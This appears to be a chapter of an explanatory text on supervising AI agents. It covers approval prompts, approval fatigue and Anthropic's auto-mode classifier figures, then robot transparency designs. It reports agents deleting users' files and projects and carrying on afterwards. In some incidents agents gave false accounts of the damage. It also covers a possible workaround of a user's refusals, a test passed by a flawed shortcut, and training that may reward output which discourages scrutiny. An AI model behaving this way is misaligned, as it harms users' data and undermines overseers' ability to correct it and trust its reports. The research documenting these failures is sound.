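An *AI agent* is an AI model that carries out a task in many steps by using tools such as files, commands and websites, so its mistakes can take effect before anyone has looked at them. The person supervising it often has no chance to check first, unlike a radiologist who doubts an AI's warning and can order another scan before anyone treats the patient. Most of the evidence comes from programmers, who were the first to use agents heavily.

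### Many actions instead of one answer

The teachers in Greece and the physicians in Marburg judged one answer at a time, and nothing happened until they had decided. An agent receives a goal, makes a plan, and changes the plan when it runs into errors. A programming agent can run hundreds of commands in one session, usually with the same access to the computer as its user.

Reading everything an agent produces can take longer than doing the task. *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), written by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, gives the example of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents. Researchers asked it which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to find the answer. At 240 words a minute, a user would need half an hour to read them.

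Some of an agent's actions also leave no trace in the finished product. A programmer who reads the code an agent has written will not see that the agent deleted a folder or opened a file of passwords along the way. In the late summer of 2026, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use programming agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Someone who did this only for harmless requests to read project files would count towards that figure. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions without close review more often than those who did not. This may be because heavy users hear of more incidents and face more requests.

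### One permission request, from display to click

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. A user asks it to replace the word "hello" with "replaced" in foo, a file in the folder above the project. The model writes a command to do this. The program that runs the model's commands, known as the *harness*, checks the text of the command against a list of rules. A rule can allow a command, forbid it or leave the decision to the user. Here the harness stops and shows the user the command.

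The screen shows a short script that checks that the file exists, makes the replacement with an editing tool called sed, and searches the file for both words. The user can choose to approve the command and not be asked about similar edits in future. When the user clicks yes, the harness runs the script and returns the result to the model, which writes its next command.

| What the user needs to know | What the screen shows |
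|---|---|
| Which file will change | Its name, after two dots that mean "one folder up" |
| What will happen to it | The instruction, for anyone who can read sed |
| How much of the file will change | Nothing |
| Whether the change can be undone | Nothing, and this form of the command keeps no copy |
| What "don't ask again" will cover | The tool's name, but not the files it may edit later |

A request to run a setup script can look routine, but approving it authorises everything in the script, which the user can't see. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of approval designs, found that most approval requests in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. Typically, only people with technical knowledge can judge such a line.

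Even a supervisor who understands a command may miss the problem with it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches", which are parallel versions of a project's code. The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine, and a programmer could understand the command without noticing that ambiguity in the request.

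Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 software practitioners how they handle these requests, allowing more than one answer. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. Only 32% said they check which file the request names. About three quarters said they check more carefully when a request is to write, delete or gain extra privileges, which is sensible if they can recognise such requests. These answers are self-reported, so they probably overstate how careful the practitioners are.

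Refusing an agent's request stops one command, but the user may have meant to rule out the whole approach. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that he had turned down several requests from Codex while it was fixing a fault. After a while the requests stopped but the work went on, and he could not tell whether the agent had found an acceptable alternative or a way around his refusal.

### Approval fatigue

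*Approval fatigue* is the decline in attention that comes from approving many requests in a row. One practitioner in the same interviews complained about having to click something every ten seconds, and another admitted that after enough similar requests, they "stopped caring". In the survey, a third of respondents said they had become less careful over time.

The largest test comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In August 2026 it changed the default setting of its programming agent, Claude Code, for individual and team subscribers so that a *classifier*, a separate automated check, decides whether to approve most actions instead of the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) justifies the change partly by citing that users approve 97% of requests. In the earlier post, Anthropic put the figure at 93%.

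A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, because nearly all the commands may have been harmless. Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes. So people do object to the direction of the work, though they may do so because they prefer another plan rather than because they have spotted a danger.

The experiment is better evidence, because the right answer was known. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent in a prepared environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran. Anthropic gave the same commands to its classifier.

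| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers' over-reliance rate was therefore 86%. They also caught few of the classifier's mistakes, stopping six of the 116 commands it allowed (5%), compared with 15% of those it blocked. Perhaps the commands the classifier allowed also looked harmless to the testers.

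Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is consistent with approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Anthropic does not report whether the vendor randomized when the command appeared. If it did not, the later group may have included more people who clicked quickly and were less careful from the start.

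The testers also had nothing of their own at stake. Programmers protecting their own files might look harder, so 13.6% is probably not the rate for them. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier blocked in this experiment, and a classifier that blocked almost everything would also have scored well. In Anthropic's earlier tests, a previous version of the classifier blocked only 0.4% of harmless commands but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. Anthropic advised at the time against using it to replace careful human review where the stakes are high, and in the August post it still recommends personal review of such changes. Anthropic's own staff wrote the account, and the company had a product decision to defend.

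Even so, the gap between 143 and 937 is too large for these objections to eliminate. It matters more as an agent takes more actions. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions and each has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of being dangerous. With no review, the chance that at least one dangerous action goes through is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or 18%. A reviewer who checks all 200 actions and catches 13.6% of the dangerous ones lowers this to 16%, and one who catches 89% lowers it to about 2%.

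Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. An AI model graded how much harm each contained. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of sessions with the classifier. However, users chose their own settings, and those doing riskier work may have preferred to approve actions themselves. The flagged sessions may also differ from ordinary ones.

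An independent experiment with people who don't work in software had a less lopsided result. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, for example by spending money or reading private information. One group decided on each action individually, a second left the decisions to an automated reviewer, and a third set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action.

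Yan's figures imply that about 40% of the excessive actions were carried out with individual approval, 46% with the automated reviewer and 60% with standing rules. The participants with standing rules had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them. They approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that the agent carried out, and the other 15 ran automatically.

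Fatigue is a poor explanation here. The group with standing rules saw an average of 10.9 requests instead of 18, yet let more through, and even 18 requests are hardly enough to tire anyone. Perhaps setting the rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. Some may also have welcomed an action they had not asked for, in which case they let it through deliberately.

### Interrupting instead of approving

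By Anthropic's count, 62% of Claude Code users have at some point switched off approval requests or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with approvals off. These users can still watch the agent and interrupt it.

Anthropic studied this change in habits in a February 2026 article, which The Greek Courier reprinted as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). New users, with about ten sessions, interrupted the agent in 5% of turns (a turn is the work that follows one user message), while more experienced users did so in about 9%. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent act without approving any actions individually in about 20% of sessions, and this share rose to more than 40% after about 750 sessions.

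Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. In its view, beginners check each action before it happens and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder was more skeptical and headed its article on the figures by saying that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

Experienced users would probably interrupt more often even if they paid no more attention than beginners. A beginner who dislikes a command can refuse it at the prompt, but someone who has switched off the prompts can only interrupt. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, in which more goes wrong. People who reach 750 sessions presumably liked the product, so they may have trusted it more from the beginning. Manual approval was the default at the time, so some beginners were approving each action only because they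 had not changed the setting.

None of these figures can show whether users over-trusted the agent, because that depends on how reliable it was. If 10% of turns go wrong, users who interrupt 9% of turns could be catching nearly all the bad ones, or they could be interrupting only good ones. To find out, researchers would have to judge the turns independently and count how many of the bad ones users interrupted.

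Interrupting an agent can still work better than approving each command for catching some mistakes. The developers whom Wu and colleagues surveyed stepped in when an agent had misunderstood the task, chosen an unsuitable approach or changed more than they had requested. These mistakes develop over minutes, and a person who follows the general direction may notice them sooner than someone focused on individual commands. But a deletion can be over before anyone has read the command. An experienced user who now interrupts instead of approving each command is therefore better protected against wasted work than against sudden loss.

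Interrupting an agent also requires someone to be watching it. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69% said they interrupt or redirect agents while the agents are working, but 40% said they sometimes let them run with little monitoring. Nearly a third said they monitor an agent less once it has proved reliable.

### Checking the finished work

A user who has not followed the work can still inspect the result. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works with 36 people who could program in Python. Each completed six short tasks with an agent that wrote the code. The code was correct in two tasks. In another two, it failed the automatic checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, the code had a silent defect, which broke one of the stated requirements but passed the checks. The researchers had warned participants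 in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with a usable result. Most participants had made some effort to find the defects.

| What participants did in the tasks with a silent defect | Tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the compulsory checks | 65 |
| Looked into a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
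| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it after recognising it this way | 26 |

They fixed the other two without this kind of targeted test. In one task the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

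Complacency explains only a small part of this result. Participants relied on the compulsory checks alone in just six tasks. More often, they ran a check that could not have found the defect, such as asking the agent to "check" its own code. In five tasks they produced evidence of the defect but failed to recognise it, much as the Royal Majesty's officers had done when they looked at the letters DR and SOL.

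In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, participants rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, though these groups had only six and seven people. Experience with agents made no measurable difference.

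A visible failure seems to have made people more careful, but only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, and some defects were much harder to find than others, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. It would fit the loop Parasuraman and Manzey described, in which each uneventful success makes the next check less likely.

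The tasks were short, nobody depended on the code, and at least one participant said the low stakes had reduced her effort. The experiment also had no group that reviewed the same code from a human programmer. Programmers miss defects in their colleagues' work too, so the experiment cannot show how many of these misses were due to the agent.

Even a correct result can hide a serious mistake. Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory testing whether agents could do ordinary research tasks. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It used one fly's data to stand for all the others, when it should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those figures across the group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the final numbers fell within the permitted range and the agent passed. The researchers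 discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps.

In another task, an agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was in the air. To do this, it had to move data between two programming languages, one of which counts from zero and the other from one. An agent that overlooks this difference attaches every label to the wrong video frame, but the program still runs without errors and the graph looks plausible.

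These researchers knew the correct method and had written the test themselves, but a bad analysis still passed it. An ordinary user would have been less likely to catch the problem. The researchers could have prevented the shortcut by spelling out every step in advance, but they were reluctant to because that would have taken much of the work the agent was supposed to save, and it would not have shown whether the agent could find a sound method by itself. The cases come from a single laboratory and don't show how often such mistakes occur.

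Passi and Singh conclude that people can intervene effectively only if they know what the system can and cannot do, can observe what it is doing, and have real control over it. They think companies tend to supply pause buttons and approval requests but neglect people's ability to understand and observe the system, partly because a button is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done.

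### Damage that outlasts the session

Reviewing the result also works only if there is still time to put things right. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of programming agents misusing their access to files. Of these, 158 described actual harm, 49 described a demonstrated attack, and 83 described weaknesses that had not yet led to either.

Among the cases of harm or attack where the outcome was known, 40% involved permanent losses, 29% took considerable effort to repair, and 31% were easy to reverse. In 42% of cases, the damage reached beyond the project the agent was working on. In one report, an agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home folder, which "~" also stands for. In another, an agent deleted all of the project's code when it should have removed only the files it had created.

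In the reports that recorded what the agent did next, it carried on as though nothing had gone wrong in 68% of cases and gave a false account of what had happened in 11%. Most users noticed the damage immediately, but about 10% found it only later. In another 8% of cases, the person affected never noticed, and a security researcher reported the problem.

Zhong and colleagues identified the user's review as a contributing cause in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of them the user had set the agent to act without approval, and in 31, including some of the same reports, the approval request had not contained enough information for the user to judge it. One user switched off the protection against deletions so that an agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. But faults in the model were contributing causes in 168 reports and faults in the harness in 218,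 so most of these accidents should not be seen as failures of attention.

People are much more likely to write about a lost hard drive than about a mistake they reversed in a minute, so the percentages describe reported accidents, not how often agents damage files. They do show that some mistakes need to be caught before a final review.

### Whether supervising wears down the supervisor

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that supervising agents weakens the abilities people need to supervise them. The user has to pursue a goal, follow the agent's plan, judge individual actions and foresee their consequences, all as fast as the agent works. Few people can keep this up, so most fall back on shortcuts, such as trusting a fluent summary or assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. They approve more and think less about the work.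 Over months they may also lose the skills they need to catch mistakes, and beginners may never acquire them.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Companies often train AI models on human judgements of their output, and they may use approvals and other signs of satisfaction to evaluate agents. If tired users approve almost everything, these signals no longer distinguish good work from bad. Training would then favour whatever makes approval easier, such as confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Users would scrutinise such output even less, making their approvals even less informative.

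Suppose a developer trains an agent by counting every approval as a success, and users approve 97% of safe actions. In Anthropic's figures, testers approved 83% of dangerous actions early on and 95% after 50 requests. At the early rate, a safe action is 14 percentage points more likely to be approved than a dangerous one. At the later rate, the difference is only two points, so training would reward a smoother style of presentation that raised approval by three points more than it would reward avoiding the danger.

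Mitchell and colleagues present this as a potential mechanism and do not measure it in any product. It depends on how much weight developers give to approvals compared with tests of whether the work was right. Mitchell and colleagues point out that developers increasingly train models on feedback from other AI systems, and see this as a further reason to doubt that human feedback will correct the problem. But it would also keep some approvals from tired reviewers out of training.

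There is stronger evidence that supervision wears people down within a single session than over the long term. Anthropic's testers did worse after many requests, subject to the reservations about that comparison, but this kind of fatigue should pass with rest. The evidence for lasting harm comes mostly from other activities, such as writing essays with a language model or doing colonoscopies, where the Polish and Norwegian results conflict. There is also some evidence that supervisors can improve. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants resolved 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after the researchers had shown them how their first solutions had done. People who approve commands at work seldom get such feedback. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants did not check more often in the second round, but recognised more of the defects.

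Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections, one of which is that users will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as they happen, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The first point is convincing, but the second is less so because the change in Claude Code users' habits over a few hundred sessions may itself be a kind of adaptation, whether or not it is a good one.

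Mitchell and colleagues argue that better explanations, records and displays would help but would not solve the problem, since a tired user will not study them closely and may trust the agent more because they are there. Employers would also have to give people the rest, time and expertise that no display can provide.

The most far-reaching objection is that human supervision will become unnecessary as developers learn to make agents do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has yet shown this is possible, that laws and safety policies require supervision now, and that training on users' preferences cannot remove the need for it if those users prefer output that discourages scrutiny. A more modest version of the objection is harder to answer. As agents improve, people will catch a smaller share of their mistakes, but fewer may get through, as in the luggage example. Whether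 people are then safer depends on how much damage each remaining mistake can do, and users tend to give more reliable agents larger tasks and wider access.

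## The case for showing users everything inside the system

Passi and Singh want users to be able to observe what an agent is doing. Some researchers would go further and open up the whole system. With *full visibility*, a user can inspect everything that produces the system's behaviour: inputs, goals, plans, intermediate steps and internal states. The argument for it has four steps:

1. People over-trust a system when they cannot see how it works.
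2. Seeing how it decides shows them where it is likely to fail.
3. Once they know its limits, they trust it where it is reliable and doubt it where it is not.
4. People whose trust is calibrated in this way pay attention at the right moments and intervene in time.

Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson (2017) argue in *Designing and implementing transparency for real time inspection of autonomous robots* that users should be able to ask at any time for an accurate account of a robot's capabilities, goals, progress, sensor readings and reliability, and of anything unexpected that has happened. They imagine a robot that helps care for elderly people. A patient who finds it mysterious may refuse to use it and miss a treatment, while one who trusts it too much may keep using it after it has broken down.

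They think manuals and alarms fall short of this. A user has to find a manual, read it and understand it. An alarm for the robot's own abnormal behaviour works only if the robot can detect the fault, which nobody can guarantee. The Royal Majesty's position alarm did not detect the GPS fault.

The later steps of the argument are harder to defend. Theodorou and colleagues cite a 2003 experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which extra feedback about a system's failures helped people judge when to rely on it. This supports the link between knowing a system's limits and calibrated trust, but the feedback was about the system's errors, which people can learn about without seeing inside it. *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust* describes a more relevant experiment, by Hussein and colleagues, with a drone swarm. Trust that came from the system's reliability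 made people rely on it more, while trust that came from transparency made them better at rejecting its mistakes.

Even someone who knows a system's limits may not be watching when it reaches them, as with the Tesla driver who died in Mountain View. Theodorou and colleagues call for further work to test whether their beliefs are well founded.

### Watching a robot make decisions

In *Improving Robot Transparency* (2017), the same three researchers, Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson, tested whether seeing a robot's decisions helps people understand it. They used R5, a small tracked robot that searches an enclosed space for people. R5 has six goals, or *drives*: sleep to save its battery, protect its motors, scan ahead while moving, detect a human, back away from an obstacle, and roam. Each drive has a priority and a condition that activates it, and a more urgent drive can interrupt a less urgent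 one.

Their display, ABOD3, draws the robot's plan as a diagram. Each box flashes when the robot's software uses that part of the plan, glows more brightly with frequent use, and then fades. The researchers hid most of the lower branches, so observers mainly saw the six drives light up as the robot moved.

In the first test, 45 people watched a five-minute video of R5, 23 of them with the display. In the second, 55 adult visitors to a science centre in Bristol watched the real robot for at least three minutes, 27 of them with the display on a large monitor. Everyone then explained in their own words what the robot was doing and why, and a researcher marked the answers for accuracy.

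| | Video, no display | Video, display | In person, no display | In person, display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy (0 to 6) | 1.86 | 3.39 | 1.89 | 3.52 |
| Said they understood the robot's aim | 68% | 74% | 50% | 89% |
| Said the robot was thinking | 36% | 65% | 46% | 56% |

The display improved accuracy substantially in both tests, although nobody had explained it to the observers. But many still misunderstood the robot. One person with a science or technology degree thought it might be mapping the area to throw something into a bucket. At the science centre, only six of the 55 visitors could say why R5 sometimes stopped with its lights off. It was sleeping, and the display highlighted the sleep drive each time, so at least 21 of the 27 people who had the display missed the answer on the screen. Yet 89% of that group said they understood the robot's aim. That is a narrower question,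 but some of them were probably overconfident.

A user can understand how a robot chooses what to do without knowing its limits. R5 detected people with a heat sensor that an animal could also set off. The display could show that the robot was trying to detect a human, but the six drives did not reveal this weakness. The tests did not measure trust, and no one was asked to intervene. Studies of whether such displays help people catch errors have had mixed results. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* reviewed 17 studies, nine of which measured situation awareness. In those nine, the displays either improved it or had no effect.

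### What there is to see

A call to show users the inside of a system can refer to several kinds of information, each of which leaves something out.

| What the user can see | What it can reveal | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | The rules that programmers wrote | What the system has learned from data |
| Inputs | What the sensors or users supplied | How the system interpreted it |
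| Current goal and plan | What the system will try to do next | Why it chose that plan |
| Confidence | How likely the system rates its own success | Whether that rating is accurate |
| Reasons | The considerations behind a decision | Whether they really produced it |
| Predicted outcomes | What the system expects to happen | Events it cannot foresee |
| Logs | What happened, and in what order | Often the reasons, unless the designers included them |
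| Internal states | The values from which the output came | What those values mean to a person |

R5's display mostly showed goals and plans, which were easy to show because programmers had written them down as a plan with named parts. Many modern AI models have no such plan to display, and it is harder to say how much of their internals anyone can show.

Reasons and confidence ratings are the easiest items on the list to read, but they may not be *faithful* (that is, match what produced the behaviour). Raw internal states cannot misrepresent the computation, but few users could use them.

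### Three levels for a supervisor

In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) proposed a way for designers to choose among these kinds of information. Their model has three levels, matching the three parts of situation awareness (perception, understanding and foresight). Level 1 covers the system's current state, goals and proposed actions; level 2 covers its reasoning and the constraints on it; and level 3 covers its predictions and how uncertain they are.

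Suppose a delivery robot stops halfway across a quiet street because its distance sensor registers a smear of mud on the sensor as an object one metre ahead. A supervisor at the depot can let the robot wait or drive it out of the road by remote control.

| Level | What the supervisor sees |
|---|---|
| 1 | Stopped on the way to 14 Mill Lane. Plan: wait, then continue. |
| 2 | The distance sensor reports an object one metre ahead, but the camera finds nothing. The robot must stop if either detects an obstacle. |
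| 3 | There is a 70% chance that the path will clear within a minute. If it does not, the delivery will be ten minutes late. |

The supervisor learns from level 1 that the robot has stopped on purpose, so she will probably leave it alone. Level 2 gives her a reason to suspect the sensor. The prediction at level 3 is wrong because the robot's software treats the mud as an object that will move away.

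Chen and colleagues regard the levels as separate kinds of information, so a display need not include all three. They suggest that an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action (level 1) and its predicted outcome (level 3). Leaving out level 2 would often save time, but here it would lead the supervisor to wait for the mud to move. Errors in the system's reasoning carry over into its prediction, and she could find them in level 2, which shows that reasoning.

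Chen and colleagues want the display to help people accept the system's correct suggestions and override its wrong ones, which would lower the rates of both under-reliance and over-reliance. They write that "it is not expected that trust will increase with transparency", because a good display of an unreliable system should lower trust.

They also expect extra information to increase the operator's workload, and suggest pictures that people can take in at a glance. On a map of unmanned vehicles, for example, a larger icon could mean that a vehicle will arrive sooner, and a more solid icon could mean that it is better equipped for the task. An operator could then see why the system had not chosen the nearest vehicle.

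A later paper, *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), extends the model so that people and machines each show the other what they are doing. In one example, a simulated robot that carries soldiers' supplies displays its estimate of what the soldiers are doing. The delivery robot could similarly display "Waiting for the depot to respond", so that the supervisor would know it was relying on her.

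### A graded standard

The three-level model was meant for an operator at a screen, but other people also need to know what a robot is doing or has done. In *IEEE P7001*, Winfield, Booth and colleagues, including Theodorou and Wortham (2021), describe a draft standard from the engineering association IEEE that covers five groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. The standard requires information to be honest, relevant to the causes of the system's behaviour, and meaningful to the recipient.

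For each group, the draft grades transparency from 0 (none) to 5 (the most achievable). Applied to the delivery robot, the levels for users and accident investigators would look roughly like this:

| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual explains when the robot stops | A recording shows the street before and during the accident |
| 2 | An interactive simulation lets users put an obstacle in the robot's way | A time-stamped log lists sensor readings, commands and movements |
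| 3 | Users can ask "Why did you just do that?" and learn that the sensor detected an obstacle | The log follows a standard format and includes the decision to stop |
| 4 | Users can ask what the robot would do if the obstacle stayed there | The log also gives the reason for the decision |
| 5 | Not defined | Investigators also get tools for visualising the log |

Each level for investigators builds on the one below it, but a robot can meet a higher level for users without meeting the lower ones. At the higher levels for certifiers, the certifiers may also need the source code and, for systems that learn, details of the training data.

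None of the standard's user levels requires a live view of the robot's internal states. The most detailed record of its decisions goes to investigators, who see it only after an accident. The standard therefore supports full visibility for users less strongly than its highest levels might suggest.

A system complies if it reaches level 1 for just one group, so a manual can be enough. Winfield and colleagues say riskier systems will generally need higher levels, and that an assessment of the ethical risks should guide the choice of level. In one of their examples, a robot vacuum cleaner for hospitals doesn't have to answer users' questions, because it has only a few behaviours and signals them with lights and sounds.

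IEEE published the standard as 7001–2021. *Physiological data for affective computing in HRI with anthropomorphic service robots* describes a service robot whose designers followed the standard by having the robot give people more information, supported by gestures and signs in the room. Winfield and colleagues cite a survey in which transparency appeared in 73 of 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI, more than any other principle. Some laws now require forms of it.

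### Five things that must go right

A display can prevent an accident only if it shows the relevant information, the information is accurate, and the user reads it, understands it and acts on it. Suppose a van is approaching the stopped delivery robot. Each probability below assumes that the earlier conditions hold, and the numbers are only illustrative.

| Condition | With the delivery robot | Chance |
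|---|---|---|
| Shown | The display includes the disagreement between the sensor and the camera | 0.9 |
| Faithful | The sensor reading is the real reason the robot stopped | 0.9 |
| Read | The supervisor looks at this information in time | 0.5 |
| Understood | She realises that the sensor may be wrong | 0.6 |
| Acted on | She moves the robot before the van arrives | 0.8 |

The chance that all five conditions hold is

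0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 ≈ 0.19

so the display prevents the accident about 19% of the time, although no single condition has less than an even chance.

Full visibility directly improves only the first condition, and perhaps the second. If the display always showed the relevant information and was always faithful, the overall chance would rise from 19% to 24%. Raising the chance that the supervisor reads the information from 0.5 to 0.9 would instead bring the overall chance to 35%. Showing everything can also make the important part harder to find. If it raised the chance that the display shows the relevant information from 0.9 to 1 but lowered the chance that the supervisor reads it from 0.5 to 0.4, the overall chance would fall to 17%.

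This chain has broken at different points in real accidents. The Royal Majesty's officers looked at the warning on the GPS screen without taking it in. The pilots of Asiana 214 never noticed the change to HOLD and might not have understood it if they had.

The supervisor may also notice the danger without the display, for example in the video from the robot's camera. Suppose she would do this 30% of the time, independently of whether the display works. Together, the two would prevent the accident 1 − 0.7 × 0.81, or about 43% of the time. But if she came to depend on the display and noticed the danger by herself only 10% of the time, the total would fall to about 27%, which is less than the 30% she would prevent with no display.

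Before the Uber crash in Tempe, a display of the software's internal states would have shown its changing classifications of Elaine Herzberg, but an employee reading the display would have been looking away from the road.

### Too much to take in

Defenders of transparency accept that too much information can overwhelm people. Theodorou and colleagues say that showing everything to everyone all the time could make a system unusable. A robot's software may use parts of its plan thousands of times a minute, far faster than anyone can follow. They propose letting users choose how much detail they see. A casual user might see a progress bar, while a developer could open each part of the plan and trace what had activated it.

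*Human-Collective Visualization Transparency* (Roundtree, Cody and colleagues, 2020) provides some support for simpler displays. Operators in the study helped four groups of 200 simulated drones choose the best of several targets. They did better with a display that represented each group as a whole than with one that showed every drone, and differences in their individual abilities mattered less. However, the paper also cites a study in which simplified displays worked worse for guiding a swarm toward or away from a place.

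A summary also hides whatever its designer did not expect to matter. For example, if one drone in 200 fails, the group's average hardly changes. A system could let users open the details themselves. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* describes an experiment in which participants chose between a low and a high level of detail for each decision. But people who over-trust a system have little reason to ask for more detail, so those who need it most may be the least likely to ask.

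Andrada, Clowes and Smart, in *Varieties of Transparency*, raise a related problem. They distinguish seeing *into* a technology, to learn how it works, from seeing *through* it, as people do when they use a familiar tool without thinking about it. Studying a system's workings takes attention away from the task. They think designers should support both kinds of transparency, and one way would be to let people study the system before or after the task. That could improve their general knowledge of its limits, but it would not help them notice that a sensor had just failed.

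Designers can also make live information easier to follow. Rotsidis, Theodorou and Wortham built a version of the robot display that shows goals and priorities in augmented reality, so people don't have to look back and forth between the robot and a separate screen. *Transparency for robots and autonomous systems* (2020), a book-length defence of transparency, includes a case study of a robot that mutters.

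### Machines that people read as minds

People often explain a robot's behaviour as they would a person's, by supposing that it wants or believes something. Páez (2020), in *Robot Mindreading and the Problem of Trust*, argues that designers who encourage this may make the real causes of a robot's decisions harder to see. His example is "AI rationalization", a method by Ehsan and colleagues that produces the explanation a human might have given for the same action. Páez writes that "in a sense, we have created lying robots", because these explanations, though quick and easy to understand, are not meant to describe how the system reached its decision.

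For the delivery robot, such an explanation might be "I'm waiting for someone to pass", which sounds sensible but would draw the supervisor's attention away from the faulty sensor. In *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness*, Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025) see the human tendency as an opportunity as well as a risk, because a robot whose movements clearly express its intentions is easier to work with. They also warn that explanations from language models can be convincing but misleading.

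Páez thinks live displays such as the one for R5 are a promising solution, partly because seeing a robot's software makes it hard to think the robot has a human-like mind. The tests only partly support him. People who saw the display understood R5 better, but in the video test they were also more likely to say that it was thinking. That difference was barely significant and did not clearly recur at the science centre. Páez also points out that there is too little evidence to say how often people really attribute mental states to robots, or whether doing so makes them trust robots more.

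Páez concludes that the right amount of opacity depends on what a robot is for and how much harm it could do. A companion robot may be less useful if its user keeps seeing how it works. Wortham and Theodorou also examine this tension in *Robot transparency, trust and utility*. But a companion that depends on its user forgetting it is a machine may break a rule in the *Principles of Robotics*, issued by a British research council, that robots should not deceive vulnerable users. When a wrong decision could injure someone, Páez thinks the explanation has to match the real decision process.

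### Visibility for users or for experts

Theodorou and colleagues cite a field study by Tullio and colleagues in which people without technical training did not understand or remember technical information such as sensor readings, but could grasp at least some basic ideas of machine learning. This suggests that a supervisor could understand that two sensors disagree but might learn little from the raw readings.

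Experts have more use for full access. Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson point out in *Robot transparency* that even designers have trouble working out what their own robots are doing just by watching them. Access to the plan and the sensor readings lets designers find and correct faults. But detailed records can contain private information and attract hackers. Theodorou and colleagues reply that secrecy is poor protection and that a live view of a robot's goals can help people spot an attack. They also say that developers should secure the data and tell users what they collect.

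Giving experts full access is easier to justify than giving it to every user, but it improves safety by helping experts prevent faults, rather than by helping users catch them. An engineer who studied the delivery robot's logs might discover that mud often blocks the sensor and fit a device to clean it. The supervisor would then have one fewer fault to catch, even if she never saw the logs.

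## How much of a modern AI model's internals can be shown

Today's chatbots and AI agents run on *neural networks*. Developers choose a network's general structure and train it on huge amounts of data, which sets billions of numbers called *weights*. Nobody writes a plan for it like the robot R5's. When a user types a question, the network converts the text into lists of numbers and combines them with the weights through many layers to produce the next piece of text. The numbers it calculates along the way are its *activations*.

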